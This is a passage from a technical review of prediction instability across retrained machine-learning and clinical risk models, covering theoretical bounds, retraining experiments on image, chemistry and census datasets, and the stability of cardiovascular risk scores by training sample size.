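Suppose a letter reports a drug reaction, so its true value is 1, and the models predict 0.8 and 0.4. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36. The average prediction is 0.6, with a squared error of 0.16. The formula gives D = 2 × (0.04 + 0.36 − 0.32) = 0.16, which is the square of the difference between the predictions, 0.4.

Averaging two models changes nothing if they are identical, and it helps more the more they differ. Statisticians have long used this relationship to calculate how much averaging improves accuracy. Eaton and colleagues use it in reverse to show that if averaging could improve accuracy only a little, the models can't differ by much. Their argument doesn't require building the averaged model.

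Two models' predictions can differ a lot even when averaging them reduces the MSE only slightly, again because D is a mean of squared differences. Suppose two models each have an MSE of 0.15 and their average has an MSE of 0.14. Then D is 2 × (0.30 − 0.28) = 0.04, so the two predictions typically differ by √0.04 = 0.2, for example 0.4 and 0.6.

The simplest application is stacking, in which a developer trains k models independently and combines their predictions by linear regression. Let R_k be the expected MSE with k models. Two developers each stack their own k models. The average of their two results is one possible combination of all 2k models, so on average its error can't be below R_2k, the error of the best such combination. Putting R_k and R_2k into the identity gives

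expected D ≤ 4 × (R_k − R_2k).

If doubling from 10 to 20 models would lower the MSE from 0.150 to 0.148, two independent stacks of 10 have an expected D of at most 0.008, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.09. Eaton and colleagues construct cases that come arbitrarily close to the bound, so the factor of 4 can't be reduced in general. They also prove similar bounds for neural networks and regression trees, provided that training finds nearly the best model of a given size.

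Stacked models can agree closely without being accurate. If nearly all base models are useless and a very rare one is perfect, error stays high until k, the number of base models in a stack, is large enough to include the rare one. Before that point, doubling k barely reduces error, so two stacks agree closely.

The bound is weak as a guarantee made in advance. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the error curve has to flatten somewhere, but the worst-case argument allows k to be as large as 2¹⁰⁰ before doubling k lowers the error by no more than 0.01. A developer therefore has to measure the curve on held-out data. The analysis also assumes that the regression finds the best combination for the whole population, whereas a real regression uses a finite sample.

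For classifiers, the main limitation of D is that it measures differences between numerical predictions, not between the labels assigned by applying a threshold. If one model gave every item 0.49 and the other gave every item 0.51, D would be only 0.0004, but with a threshold of 0.5 they would disagree on every label. A small D limits label disagreement only if few predictions are near the threshold. For example, suppose D is 0.0001 and 5% of the first model's predictions are within 0.1 of the threshold. The models can label any other item differently only if their predictions for it differ by at least 0.1, which can happen on at most 0.0001/0.1² = 1% of items. They can then disagree on at most 6% of labels.

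### When disagreement equals error

The theorem of Jiang and colleagues concerns labels directly: average disagreement equals average error if the retrained classifiers are calibrated as a group. The calculation for letters that 70% of classifiers flag works for any share q. Calibration means that, of the items that a share q of the classifiers flag, a share q is truly positive. The disagreement rate and the expected error on these items are then both

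q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

The two are equal for every value of q, so they are equal over the whole population. The proof doesn't depend on why the classifiers differ, so it covers new training samples as well as new random seeds.

The equality between error rate and disagreement doesn't hold for each item separately. If 70% of classifiers flag a positive letter, their error rate on it is 30%, but two chosen at random disagree on it 42% of the time.

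Without calibration, classifiers can disagree much less often than they err. In the cut-off illustration, they have an error rate of 25% but disagree on only 2.3% of items. At x = 0.55, more than 99% of retrained classifiers flag the item, but only 55% of such items are positive.

With plenty of training data from the same source, a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training item flags an item at x with probability x, which is also the chance that the item is positive. The retrained classifiers are therefore calibrated, and their error and disagreement are both one third. This rule reproduces the random variation in the training labels, which the cut-off mostly averages out. The neural networks that Jiang and colleagues tested fitted nearly all of their training labels, which may partly explain why their disagreement was so close to their error.

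When calibration is imperfect, the theorem limits the gap between average disagreement and average error to at most a measure of calibration error. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 100 networks for each source of variation, trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. With separate training data, average error was 34.1% and average disagreement was 35.4%. With new starting weights only, average error was 33.7%, average disagreement was 30.7%, and the calibration error was about twice as large as with separate data. In both cases the bound was more than three times the actual gap. The theorem concerns averages over many retrainings, so it doesn't explain why the results for a single pair of networks were usually close to those averages.

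Kirsch and Gal call the argument circular because checking calibration requires labels, and someone who has the labels can measure the error directly. It is also unsafe to assume that calibration carries over from the old data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and also tested them on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but adds pictures from ImageNet. Calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10, and on both datasets it declined as disagreement rose.

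Kirsch and Gal also found that error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, even where calibration was poor. The pattern may therefore hold in cases that its explanation doesn't cover. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict performance under distribution shift, gives similar evidence. Calibration failed on two shifted image collections, but the rank correlation between agreement and actual performance was still 0.93 on one and 0.98 on the other, which had the worse calibration. A good ranking shows which cases have more errors, but it doesn't make the disagreement rate a reliable estimate of how many there are.

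### Changing a single training item

In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026) ask how a small change in the data affects the Rashomon set, the set of models whose error is below a chosen limit. Their theorem compares two training samples that differ in only one item, with the same error limit for both.

Suppose two samples of 100 letters share 99 of them, and the remaining letter is vague in one sample and clear in the other. A classifier is acceptable on a sample if it makes at most 10 mistakes there. One that mislabels 10 of the shared letters, gets the clear letter right and gets the vague one wrong is acceptable on the sample with the clear letter, where it makes 10 mistakes, but not on the other, where it makes 11. If no acceptable classifier gets the vague letter right and the clear one wrong, then every classifier acceptable on the sample with the vague letter is also acceptable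 on the other.

The sample with the harder item therefore has the same Rashomon set or a smaller one. Ambiguity, the share of items on which at least two models in the set conflict, can't increase when models are removed from the set. By the same theorem, the two classes overlap at least as much in this sample as in the other. Overlap is the area that the distributions of the two classes have in common. For two equally common classes, the lowest possible error is half the overlap. In the cut-off illustration, the overlap is 0.5, so the lowest possible error is 25%.

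The theorem counts mistakes and rests on these assumptions:

- Every model in either Rashomon set has at least as much loss on the harder item as on the easier one.
- The same is true of the best possible model for each sample.
- The two classes are equally common, which the proof uses to link overlap to error.

Good models may differ on which of two items is harder if both are near the decision boundary. Retraining is also most likely to change the predicted labels of such items.

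Earlier studies concluded that good models conflict more when classes overlap more. Ganesh and colleagues conclude the opposite, but the two conclusions are compatible because the studies set error limits differently. The earlier studies compared different tasks and set a separate limit for each. Suppose the best model has 5% error on an easy task and 20% on a noisy one, and each limit is one point higher. Models with up to 21% error then qualify on the noisy task, and there may be many different ones. Ganesh and colleagues instead compare versions of one task and use the same limit for all of them, arguing that preparing the data differently shouldn't change what counts as a good model. With the limit fixed, harder data can only exclude models.

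The result is a conjecture for samples that differ in many items. Ganesh and colleagues can prove it if the assumptions hold for every changed item, but they concede that this becomes less realistic as more items change. They tested it by adding differently chosen batches of labelled people to a sample for predicting income. More overlap generally went with less ambiguity, as they expected. The average rank correlations between overlap and ambiguity ranged from −0.44 to −0.84 for logistic regression but only from −0.01 to −0.41 for random forests, with standard deviations of 0.30 or more.

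Independent sampling is far from the situation in the theorem, because two random samples of 800 letters from the hospital's archive of 100,000 would share only about six. The theorem also describes which models would be acceptable, not which one a learning algorithm will return, so it doesn't predict how often two retrained classifiers disagree. It is more relevant to choices in preparing a single dataset, such as how to fill in missing values. In an experiment on income prediction, ambiguity ranged from 14% to 24% depending on that choice alone.

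### Why accuracy hardly changes between runs

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) provides the best evidence that variation between training runs is largely harmless. Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set, a gap that might tempt a developer to keep the best run.

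To test whether the runs with high accuracy were really better, Jordan split the test set in half. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Each image had its own probability of being classified correctly, and a run's result on one image was almost independent of its results on the others. If the results were fully independent, test accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points between runs, and the actual figure was 0.149. From this small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on the distribution the test images came from had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, so by this measure nearly all runs were equally good.

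Networks trained for only a short time were an exception and did differ in quality. Versions of the language model BERT-large that Jordan fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases differed too, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points in underlying accuracy. Distribution shift also increased the variation. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 on sketches.

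Jordan's runs all used the same training data, so they don't show how much a new sample would change the decision rule. For some classifiers, the effect of a new sample is very different from the effect of a new seed. A regularised linear model reaches practically the same solution whatever the seed, and its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 points in Jordan's test. A new sample would still move that solution, as it moves the cut-off in the illustration.

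Individual labels can vary between runs even when overall accuracy is stable. One CIFAR-10 test image got the right label in 36.2% of the 60,000 runs, although the runs were almost equally accurate overall. If two runs are chosen at random, there is about a 46% chance that one labels this image correctly and the other doesn't.

The coin model explains how both can be true. If a share ε of runs misclassify an item, its result has a variance of ε(1 − ε), and with two classes a pair of runs disagrees on it with probability 2ε(1 − ε), exactly twice as much. For independent errors, the variance of accuracy on n items is therefore the average disagreement rate divided by 2n. With a disagreement rate of 10%, this gives:

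| Items classified | Standard deviation of accuracy between runs (percentage points) | Items labelled differently by two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 100,000 |

Accuracy becomes more stable as the dataset grows because gains on some items offset losses on others. But a correct label on someone else's letter doesn't help a patient whose letter one run flags and the other misses.

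## Retraining experiments on benchmark datasets

Jordan's networks differed only in their random seed. To measure how many labels depend on the training sample, researchers train the same kind of classifier on several samples and apply each version to the same test items. Labelling many fresh samples is expensive, so they usually resample or alter a single labelled dataset. Prastalo and Jablonka did this for small scientific datasets in 2026. Earlier experiments used data on faces, incomes and criminal records, and some changed the training sample much less.

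### Ten retrainings on each of nine chemistry datasets

Prastalo and Jablonka started with 17 datasets of molecules and materials, each with two classes, such as toxic and harmless. They kept nine that had at least 60 test items and on which the classifier was at least five percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common class. If a classifier has learned little more than which class is more common, changes in the labels it assigns are hard to interpret.

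For each dataset, they set aside a fixed test set and drew ten bootstrap samples from the remaining items. They trained a small neural network with two hidden layers on each sample. For most datasets, the network's input was a "fingerprint", a list of 2,048 zeros and ones showing which small structures a molecule contains. They applied all ten networks to the test set, counted the conflicting labels for each of the 45 pairs of networks, and averaged the counts.

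| Dataset | Training items | Test items | Average gap in accuracy (points) | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI (liver injury) | 304 | 76 | 4.1 | 27.6% | 16.8% | 70% |
| CYP2D6 (processing by a liver enzyme) | 427 | 106 | 4.2 | 24.8% | 13.3% | 73% |
| Pgp (effect on a transport protein) | 780 | 194 | 2.0 | 15.8% | 10.3% | 67% |
| BACE (activity against an enzyme) | 968 | 242 | 1.8 | 22.1% | 16.1% | 64% |
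| TADF (light-emitting molecules) | 1,007 | 428 | 1.3 | 19.4% | 12.7% | 67% |
| MOF-thermal (heat stability) | 1,251 | 627 | 1.5 | 28.2% | 21.8% | 61% |
| BBB-Martins (entry into the brain) | 1,300 | 324 | 1.7 | 13.3% | 8.0% | 70% |
| BBBP (entry into the brain) | 1,305 | 326 | 1.5 | 16.2% | 8.5% | 74% |
| AMES (causing mutations) | 4,658 | 1,164 | 1.6 | 22.1% | 15.2% | 66% |

The last column follows from the error and disagreement rates. It is the share of one network's mistakes that the other network also makes.

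Between two retrainings, accuracy differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, while 8.0% to 21.8% of the labels changed. On most of the datasets, the gap in accuracy is about what chance would produce. If each changed label is equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake, independently of the others, the average gap is √(2d/(πn)) for a disagreement rate d and n test items. This gives 1.5 points for MOF-thermal, the same as the measured gap, and 2.1 points for BACE, where the measured gap was 1.8. The measured gap was more than half a point larger than the predicted gap only on CYP2D6 and AMES, so some retrainings on those two datasets may really have been better than others.

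The range of 8.0–21.8% depends partly on which datasets Prastalo and Jablonka included. They left out one on gut absorption, which narrowly missed the five-point requirement and had a disagreement rate of only 2.1%. They also left out one on porous materials, although their stated rule would have kept it because the classifier beat the simple guess by 11.9 points.

Retraining other kinds of network also produced disagreement. On BACE, a network that works on the graph of atoms and bonds had a disagreement rate of 23.0%. ChemBERTa, a language model pretrained on chemical formulas written as text, had rates of 15.9% on BACE, 3.3% on BBB-Martins and 27.8% on DILI. Outside chemistry, an image network retrained to tell water birds from land birds had an error rate of 12.4% and a disagreement rate of 11.1%.

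Chemists often need only a short list of the most promising molecules to test, rather than a label for every molecule. These lists were even less stable. For BACE, lists of the ten highest-scoring molecules from two retrainings had an average positive overlap of 0.24, which means they shared about four molecules. For AMES the overlap was 0.03, or fewer than one molecule. Yet 92% of the molecules listed for BACE and 89% of those listed for AMES were true positives. The BACE test set contains more than 100 active molecules, so two lists of ten can both be almost entirely correct and still share few molecules.

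### Mistakes that both classifiers make

The disagreement rate was lower than the error rate on all nine datasets. For example, it was 16.1% against 22.1% on BACE, and 8.0% against 13.3% on BBB-Martins. The share of molecules that two networks both get wrong is the error rate minus half the disagreement rate, which for BACE is 22.1% − 16.1%/2, or about 14%.

When one BACE network mislabels a molecule, the probability that the other does too is 64%. It would be 22% if their mistakes were independent, and 50% if their disagreement rate equalled their error rate, as Jiang and colleagues found for image networks. Across the nine datasets, this probability ranged from 61% to 74%.

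Shared mistakes can have several causes. Two molecules may have nearly the same fingerprint but belong to different classes, or the laboratory measurement behind a label may be wrong. The original dataset may also lack examples of some kind of molecule, in which case its bootstrap samples lack them too. In the BACE test set, two networks disagree on about 39 molecules and agree on the wrong label for about 34 more, so a chemist who checked only the disagreements would miss those 34 errors.

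### Less stable labels in the rarer class

Averages over a whole test set can hide differences between the classes. On the three datasets with the most uneven classes, Prastalo and Jablonka found that labels changed two to four times as often in the rarer class.

| Dataset | Rarer class | Its share of the test set | Disagreement in the rarer class | Disagreement in the commoner class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
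| CYP2D6 | Drugs that the enzyme processes | 30% | 25.1% | 8.2% |
| BBB-Martins | Drugs that stay out of the brain | 22% | 18.0% | 5.2% |
| BBBP | Drugs that stay out of the brain | 22% | 15.7% | 6.4% |

On BACE, where 44% of the molecules are active, the rates for the two classes were almost equal, at 16.6% and 15.8%. The rates probably differed on the other datasets because the classifiers had fewer training examples of the rarer class and were biased towards the more common one, which left more of the rarer items near the threshold.

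The drugs that the enzyme processes make up 30% of the CYP2D6 test set but account for more than half of its disagreements. Prastalo and Jablonka conclude that disagreement is concentrated among the positives that practitioners are looking for. That fits CYP2D6, but in the two brain datasets the negatives are the rarer, less stable class.

Recall and precision sometimes reveal this instability when accuracy doesn't. On CYP2D6, two retrainings differed by 10.5 points in recall and 9.9 in precision, but by only 4.2 in accuracy. On AMES, recall differed by only 1.4 points, equivalent to about 8 of the roughly 594 chemicals that cause mutations, although about 97 of them changed label. The difference in recall was small because nearly as many went from missed to found as from found to missed.

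### The effect of more training data

Prastalo and Jablonka tested how the amount of training data affects disagreement by varying it within one dataset, BACE. They put the molecules in a random order, took the first 200, 300 and so on, and retrained ten times at each size. They used a single dataset because some tasks are harder than others, so comparing datasets of different sizes doesn't isolate the effect of size. AMES, for example, has more than three times as many training items as BBB-Martins but almost twice the disagreement rate.

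| Molecules available for training | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 18.2% | 19.6% | 18.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% | 17.4% | 16.1% |

Disagreement fell somewhat with more data, but not steadily. If it had fallen in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as in the cut-off illustration, it would have dropped from 18.2% to about 8.3%.

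Prastalo and Jablonka interpret the levelling off as a floor below which disagreement won't fall. The evidence for a floor is weak, because a slow decline would look much the same over a fivefold range of sizes. The rate given earlier for nearest-neighbour classifiers would predict a fall from 18.2% to only 14.5% for a method that assumes only smoothness and uses ten features. The fingerprints have 2,048 features, so the predicted fall would be even smaller. When Prastalo and Jablonka repeated the test with two other random orders, the distance between two networks' predicted probabilities varied by up to 30% at the same sample size. The rise after 800 molecules appeared in only two of the three orders.

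### Removing a single training record

A much smaller change to the training data can also change the labels a classifier predicts. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) trained neural networks with and without one record. They kept the random seed and starting weights the same and switched off random variation in the graphics processor's calculations.

One of the datasets was Adult, a collection of US census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Removing one 39-year-old man's record from the training data changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset. One of these was for a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree. The network trained with the man's record predicted that she earned more than $50,000, with a confidence of 0.87, but the network trained without it predicted that she did not.

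Networks trained to decide whether two photographs show the same person disagreed on 12% of predictions when their training sets differed in one image, although their accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. But the training program still paired photographs at random, which may have caused some of the disagreement. Black and Fredrikson report similar behaviour on a smaller dataset with fixed pairs.

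Black and Fredrikson's best-known figures count every item whose label changed at least once when they removed 100 different records one at a time (50 for the faces). Depending on the dataset, this was about 4–77% of items, including roughly 10% for Adult and 77% for the faces. These figures are higher than the disagreement rate between two classifiers and aren't comparable to it, because the count can only grow as more records are tried.

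A 2% change is still surprisingly large for one record out of about 15,000. In the cut-off illustration, removing a single item would barely move the cut-off, and only labels right next to it could change. A neural network's boundary is more flexible and can shift in places far from the removed record. On most of the datasets, the original network had made many of the affected predictions with a confidence above 0.9, so they weren't borderline.

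Some of the effect may also come from the order of the training records. Removing one of 15,000 records usually changes how the same seed shuffles the rest, and small differences early in training can grow. Removing a record would then act partly like changing the seed.

### Resampling records about people

Cooper and colleagues resampled the whole training set instead of removing one record. In their 2023 experiments, they divided each dataset into training and test items in several ways, usually ten, and trained 101 classifiers on bootstrap samples for each division. They then calculated each person's "self-consistency", the probability that two of these classifiers give that person the same label. It is one minus the disagreement rate for that person. If B₀ of the B classifiers predict one class and B₁ the other, self-consistency is

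1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

If 18 classifiers predict one class for a person and 83 predict the other, that person's self-consistency is about 0.7. An even split gives the minimum, about 0.5.

Cooper and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, on the COMPAS records of American defendants. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5. These shares imply that two forests disagreed on roughly 20–40% of people on average. The forests' error rate was 36–37%.

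The share of people with a self-consistency below 0.75 depended heavily on the type of model, as this table shows. Two retrained classifiers disagree about these people more than a quarter of the time. Cooper and colleagues report results separately for two groups, by race for COMPAS and by sex for the other datasets, and the ranges cover both groups.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | Decision tree |
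|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,167 people) | 22–23% | 54% | 62–64% |
| Adult (30,162 people) | 2–4% | 11–28% | 18–38% |
| Taiwan Credit (30,000 people) | 2–3% | 24–28% | 57–60% |

On the Taiwanese data, which concern missed credit card payments, logistic regression had an error rate of 18–21%, and decision trees had an error rate of 27–29%. The trees made about 1.4 times as many mistakes but gave unstable predictions for more than 20 times as many people.

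The difference probably comes from how closely the models fit their training data. On COMPAS, random forests classified about 95% of their training items correctly and logistic regression just over 70%, although their test accuracies were similar. The forests, like a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training item, fit chance variation that differs from sample to sample.

In a much larger dataset of 195,665 Californian census records, about half of the people still had a self-consistency below 0.75 when the classifier was a decision tree, but only about 1% did with logistic regression. A large dataset therefore does not guarantee stable labels if the model is flexible enough to fit individual records.

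### Why different weights need not mean different labels

Comparing the weights of two classifiers is a poor way to estimate how often they disagree. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and assigns a label by comparing the total with a threshold. Training it on another sample can change the weights a lot while changing very few of the labels.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, and is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If two linear classifiers that detect toxic comments have weight vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.25, the angle between the vectors is about 76 degrees, so the classifiers look very different. If the comments were spread equally in all directions around the two boundaries, the classifiers would disagree on 76/180, or 42%, of them.

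Real features are rarely spread so evenly. Suppose there are only two features, and the first has ten times the standard deviation of the second. One classifier has the weights 1 and 0.775, and the other has 1 and −0.775. The two weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.25, but the first feature determines nearly all of both totals. If the features are independent and normally distributed around a threshold of zero, the classifiers disagree on only about 5% of comments.

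When features carry the same information, classifiers with different weights can make the same predictions. If two insults always occur together, one classifier can put all its weight on the first and another can put it all on the second. Their weights then have a cosine similarity of zero, yet they label every comment identically. With 500 training comments and thousands of features, many such weightings fit the sample about equally well.

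Conversely, two classifiers with almost the same weights can disagree often if many comments are close to the threshold.

### The same data with a new seed

Prastalo and Jablonka changed the starting weights along with the bootstrap sample, so the starting weights could have caused some of the disagreement. One of their comparisons gives an estimate of how much. They trained five networks with different starting weights on each bootstrap sample and averaged their predictions, which removes most of the effect of the starting weights without reducing the effect of the sample. Averaging changed the disagreement rate by at most 0.6 percentage points on eight of the nine datasets. On MOF-thermal, the rate fell from 21.8% to 17.2%.

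These results give rough estimates of the seed's share of the variance. Averaging five networks removes four fifths of the variance that comes from the seed. If disagreement is proportional to the spread of the predictions, as in the cut-off illustration, the seed caused about 5% of the variance on BACE and almost half on MOF-thermal. For most of these small datasets, then, nearly all of the disagreement came from the sample.

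The seed matters much more for deep image networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Jiang and colleagues, disagreement was only 4.7 points higher with separate training data than with new starting weights alone. That difference understates the sample's contribution, because an image whose label could change for either reason counts only once. Logistic regression, by contrast, is almost unaffected by the seed, so its instability on COMPAS must have come almost entirely from the sample.

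Changing the seed can alter labels even when it affects only the starting weights of a network's last layer. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks of each of four designs on each of five medical image datasets, varying only those weights. The other layers always started from the same weights, which came from earlier training on ImageNet. The share of test images with conflicting labels ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

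These shares include every image on which even one of the 50 networks differed from the rest. If only one network differed on each conflicting ultrasound image, two randomly chosen networks would disagree on just 2% of all the images. Because the networks' average error rate was 11.5%, two of them could disagree on at most about 21% of the images on average. The 50% is therefore compatible with a rate of disagreement between two networks anywhere from much lower than on the chemistry datasets to about as high as on MOF-thermal.

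Lockfisch and colleagues describe almost all of their networks as equally valid because the confidence intervals for their accuracies overlapped. But the ultrasound test set has only 156 images, and for one design the intervals overlapped even though accuracy varied by as much as 16 points. Lockfisch and colleagues found many more differences with McNemar's test, which compares two networks on the images that exactly one of them gets right. For one design on abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the other networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. Comparing networks with the best of 50 exaggerates such differences, but some of the conflicting labels probably came from networks that really were worse.

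### How well a bootstrap imitates a new sample

A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct items in the original sample and repeats some of them. Two bootstrap samples have about 40% of the original items in common, whereas two fresh samples from a large source share almost none. Despite this overlap, a simple estimate such as the cut-off differs between two bootstrap samples by about as much, on average, as it does between two fresh samples.

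Neural networks and decision trees have no such guarantee, and all the rates that Prastalo and Jablonka report are based on the bootstrap. Splitting a larger dataset such as AMES into separate samples would be one way to check them, though each sample would be smaller.

The bootstrap probably overstates the share of mistakes that two classifiers would have in common if they were trained on separately collected molecules. That share could be lower than the 61–74% in the table. If the 968 BACE training molecules happen to include none from some family of active compounds, all ten networks may mislabel that family. A laboratory that collected its own molecules might have included some from that family and trained a classifier that labels it correctly.

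The small test sets add uncertainty that the published confidence intervals leave out. For BACE, the 95% interval for the disagreement rate is 15.6–16.7%, but this reflects only variation between pairs of networks on one set of 242 molecules. When Prastalo and Jablonka repeated the experiment with two other splits of the molecules into training and test sets, they measured 12.5% and 18.1%, both well outside that interval. The other datasets varied less, and the rate for MOF-thermal stayed between 21.6% and 22.1%.

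None of these experiments applied the classifiers to a full population. The chemistry test sets contain between 76 and 1,164 items, all from the same labelled collections as the training items. Cooper and colleagues' largest dataset has 576,978 mortgage records from Texas, but they too tested their classifiers on a held-out part of the labelled data. A drug company would apply its classifier to molecules that nobody has tested, and many of them could be unlike any in the training sample.

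## Medical risk models applied to whole patient populations

General practices in England hold records on millions of patients, enough to train a model on many separate samples and apply every version to one large population. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020) did this in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, using models that estimate a person's ten-year risk of developing cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or stroke. In the UK, people become eligible for statins, which lower cholesterol, when this estimate reaches 10%.

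### A thousand models of the same kind

Pate and colleagues analysed women and men separately. They had records for 1.97 million women and set aside 100,000 of them for validation. From the other 1.87 million, they drew 1,000 random samples of 10,000 women, each representing a training sample that a research team might have drawn. They fitted a Cox regression, a standard model of the time until an event, to each sample. Every model used the same nine predictors, including age, blood pressure and smoking, and had 13 coefficients.

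They then applied all 1,000 models to a later population, the 387,557 women on the practices' lists on 1 January 2016 who had no history of cardiovascular disease or statin treatment. These women were about five years older on average than those in the training data. The models' estimates could be compared even though nobody yet knew which women would fall ill. As a reference, Pate and colleagues also fitted the regression to all 1.87 million women. This gives the method's estimate of a woman's risk with a very large sample, which isn't necessarily her true risk.

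Medical researchers usually score risk models with the C-statistic. Among pairs of patients in which one falls ill before the other, it is the share in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who fell ill first. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the validation data, 95% of the models trained on 10,000 women had a C-statistic between 0.865 and 0.868, so they looked almost identical. But for a typical woman with a reference risk of 9–10%, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the 1,000 estimates was 5.23 percentage points wide. One model might estimate her risk at 7% and another at 12%.

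Keeping only the best models didn't narrow the range much. Among the third of models with the highest C-statistics, the range was 4.27 points, a reduction of 18%. Among the third whose average predicted risk was closest to the reference model's, after comparison with the observed rate, the range was 4.78 points. Keeping the models whose individual estimates were closest to the reference model's gave the largest reduction, to 4.04 points, but a real team couldn't select models this way because it wouldn't have the reference model.

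The C-statistic depends only on the order of the risk estimates. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that assigns a risk of 50.2–50.3% to everyone who falls ill and 50% to everyone else. Its C-statistic is perfect, but its estimates are useless to a patient. Many pairs of patients are also easy to rank in a population aged 25 to 85. A model that changes a 60-year-old woman's estimated risk from 7% to 12% will probably still rank her above nearly all women in their thirties.

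### Crossing the treatment threshold

Pate and colleagues repeated the procedure with four other sample sizes. The two smallest came from rules researchers use to plan such studies. One rule is a formula that limits overfitting and makes the estimate of average risk precise, and the other requires at least ten cases of the disease per predictor.

| Women in each training sample | C-statistic (95% of models) | Median range of estimates at 9–10% risk (points) | Chance of a model placing a woman at 14–15% risk below 10% |
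|---|---|---|---|
| 1,434 (formula) | 0.802–0.864 | 14.41 | 26.91% |
| 2,954 (ten cases per predictor) | 0.856–0.867 | 9.61 | 16.18% |
| 10,000 | 0.865–0.868 | 5.23 | 2.50% |
| 50,000 | 0.867–0.868 | 2.29 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.868 | 1.60 | under 0.01% |

With training samples of 1,434, more than a quarter of the models would classify a typical woman as ineligible for statins even though her reference risk is well above the threshold. If every woman in that group had the same 26.91% chance of being classified as ineligible, two independently trained models would disagree about a given woman 2 × 0.2691 × 0.7309 = 39% of the time. With samples of 10,000, they would disagree 5% of the time.

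Models trained on samples of 10,000 disagree more often about women closer to the threshold. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, about 15% of models would place a woman with a reference risk of 12% below the threshold, and about half would do so for a woman at 10%. For women at 4–5%, the median range of estimates is only 2.49 points, and their estimates would almost never cross the threshold.

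Several risk scores in use come from samples of the sizes that gave less stable results in the table. Pate and colleagues list the Framingham score, based on 3,969 women, and Scotland's ASSIGN score, based on 6,540. The American pooled cohort equations come from 9,098 white women but only 2,641 African-American women. QRISK3, an English score, comes from about 4 million women. These scores use different predictors and populations, so the ranges in the table are only a rough guide to their stability.

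A real team's estimates would probably vary more than those in the study. Pate and colleagues filled in missing values once, before drawing any samples, although 62% of the women had no cholesterol reading. They also used the same predictors for every sample. A team with only 10,000 patients would have to fill in missing values from its own data, and might choose its predictors from that data too. However, the estimates for men were slightly more stable than those for women, and models of other diseases could be more or less stable.

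### The effect of training size

In the cut-off illustration, variation between retrainings is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The heart-risk models follow this rule closely. Scaling the 5.23 points at 10,000 women by this rule gives 1.65 points at 100,000 women (the measured range was 1.60), 9.62 at 2,954 (measured 9.61) and 13.8 at 1,434 (measured 14.41).

Theory gives a reason to expect this when the form of the model stays the same. The second part of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives a formula for a related model of the time until an event. The variance of the logarithm of a person's estimated event rate equals a number that depends on that person's characteristics, divided by the sample size. The standard deviation is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

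As the samples grew, the C-statistic improved faster than the individual estimates. It was 0.868 with all 1.87 million women, and the median model fell short by 0.011 with 1,434 women, 0.005 with 2,954 and 0.001 with 10,000. Doubling the smallest sample roughly halved the shortfall but reduced the range of a woman's estimates by only a third. Similarly, in the cut-off illustration, the loss of accuracy shrinks with the square of the error in the boundary. With 50,000 women the median shortfall rounded to zero, but the estimates for a typical woman at 9–10% risk still had a range of 2.29 percentage points.

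Prastalo and Jablonka found no such steady improvement in their BACE test. Disagreement fell only slightly and unevenly between 200 and 968 molecules. Several differences between the studies may explain this, though neither study tested them. Each heart-risk model had 13 coefficients, so a sample of 10,000 provided about 770 women per coefficient. The chemistry networks had 2,048 inputs and many more weights than molecules, and may have fitted accidental patterns at every sample size. The chemistry test was also much noisier, because it used ten retrainings at each size instead of 1,000. Its sample sizes covered a fivefold range instead of a seventyfold one. It also counted changes of class, which depend on both how many molecules are near the threshold and how far the estimates move.

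### The same heart-attack patients with a small sample

Evidence on both sample size and flexibility comes from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in 40,830 heart-attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley and five co-authors trained one model on all these patients and another on a random 500 of them, including 35 who died. Both models were logistic regressions with eight predictors and a lasso penalty, which shrinks coefficients to limit overfitting. The small-sample model looked slightly better, with a C-statistic of 0.82 on its own training data against 0.80 for the full model.

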